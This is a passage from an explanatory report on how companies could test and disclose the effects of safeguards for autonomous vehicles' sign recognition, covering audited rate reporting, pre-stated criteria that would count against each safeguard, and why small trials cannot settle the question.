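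To protect trade secrets, companies could give the full records to an independent auditor and publish only rates per 10,000 encounters, the difference between the groups, and its margin of error. Competitors would then learn little about the size of each company's operation. Scanlon and colleagues also recommend that researchers describe the vehicles and where they operate, and take care when drawing conclusions about severe crashes from minor ones.

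Before a trial starts, the company should state which result would count against the safeguard:

| Safeguard | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Referral to a person | Vehicles respond wrongly to signs as often as without it, or needless stops and late answers cause more harm than it prevents |
| Explanation for a reviewer | Reviewers correct no more wrong readings than without it, or spoil more right ones than they gain |
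| Message to a driver or passenger | People are no more likely to correct a misread sign in time, or their needless interventions cause more harm than they prevent |
| Saliency maps for engineers | Classifiers repaired with the maps make as many errors on new roads as those repaired without them |

A small trial that finds no clear difference does not count against the safeguard. With 50,000 encounters per group and the invented rates above, researchers would expect five wrong responses without the safeguard and two or three with it, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The company should therefore also name the smallest benefit that would justify the safeguard, for example 20% fewer wrong responses. A larger trial would count against the safeguard if its results ruled out a benefit of that size.
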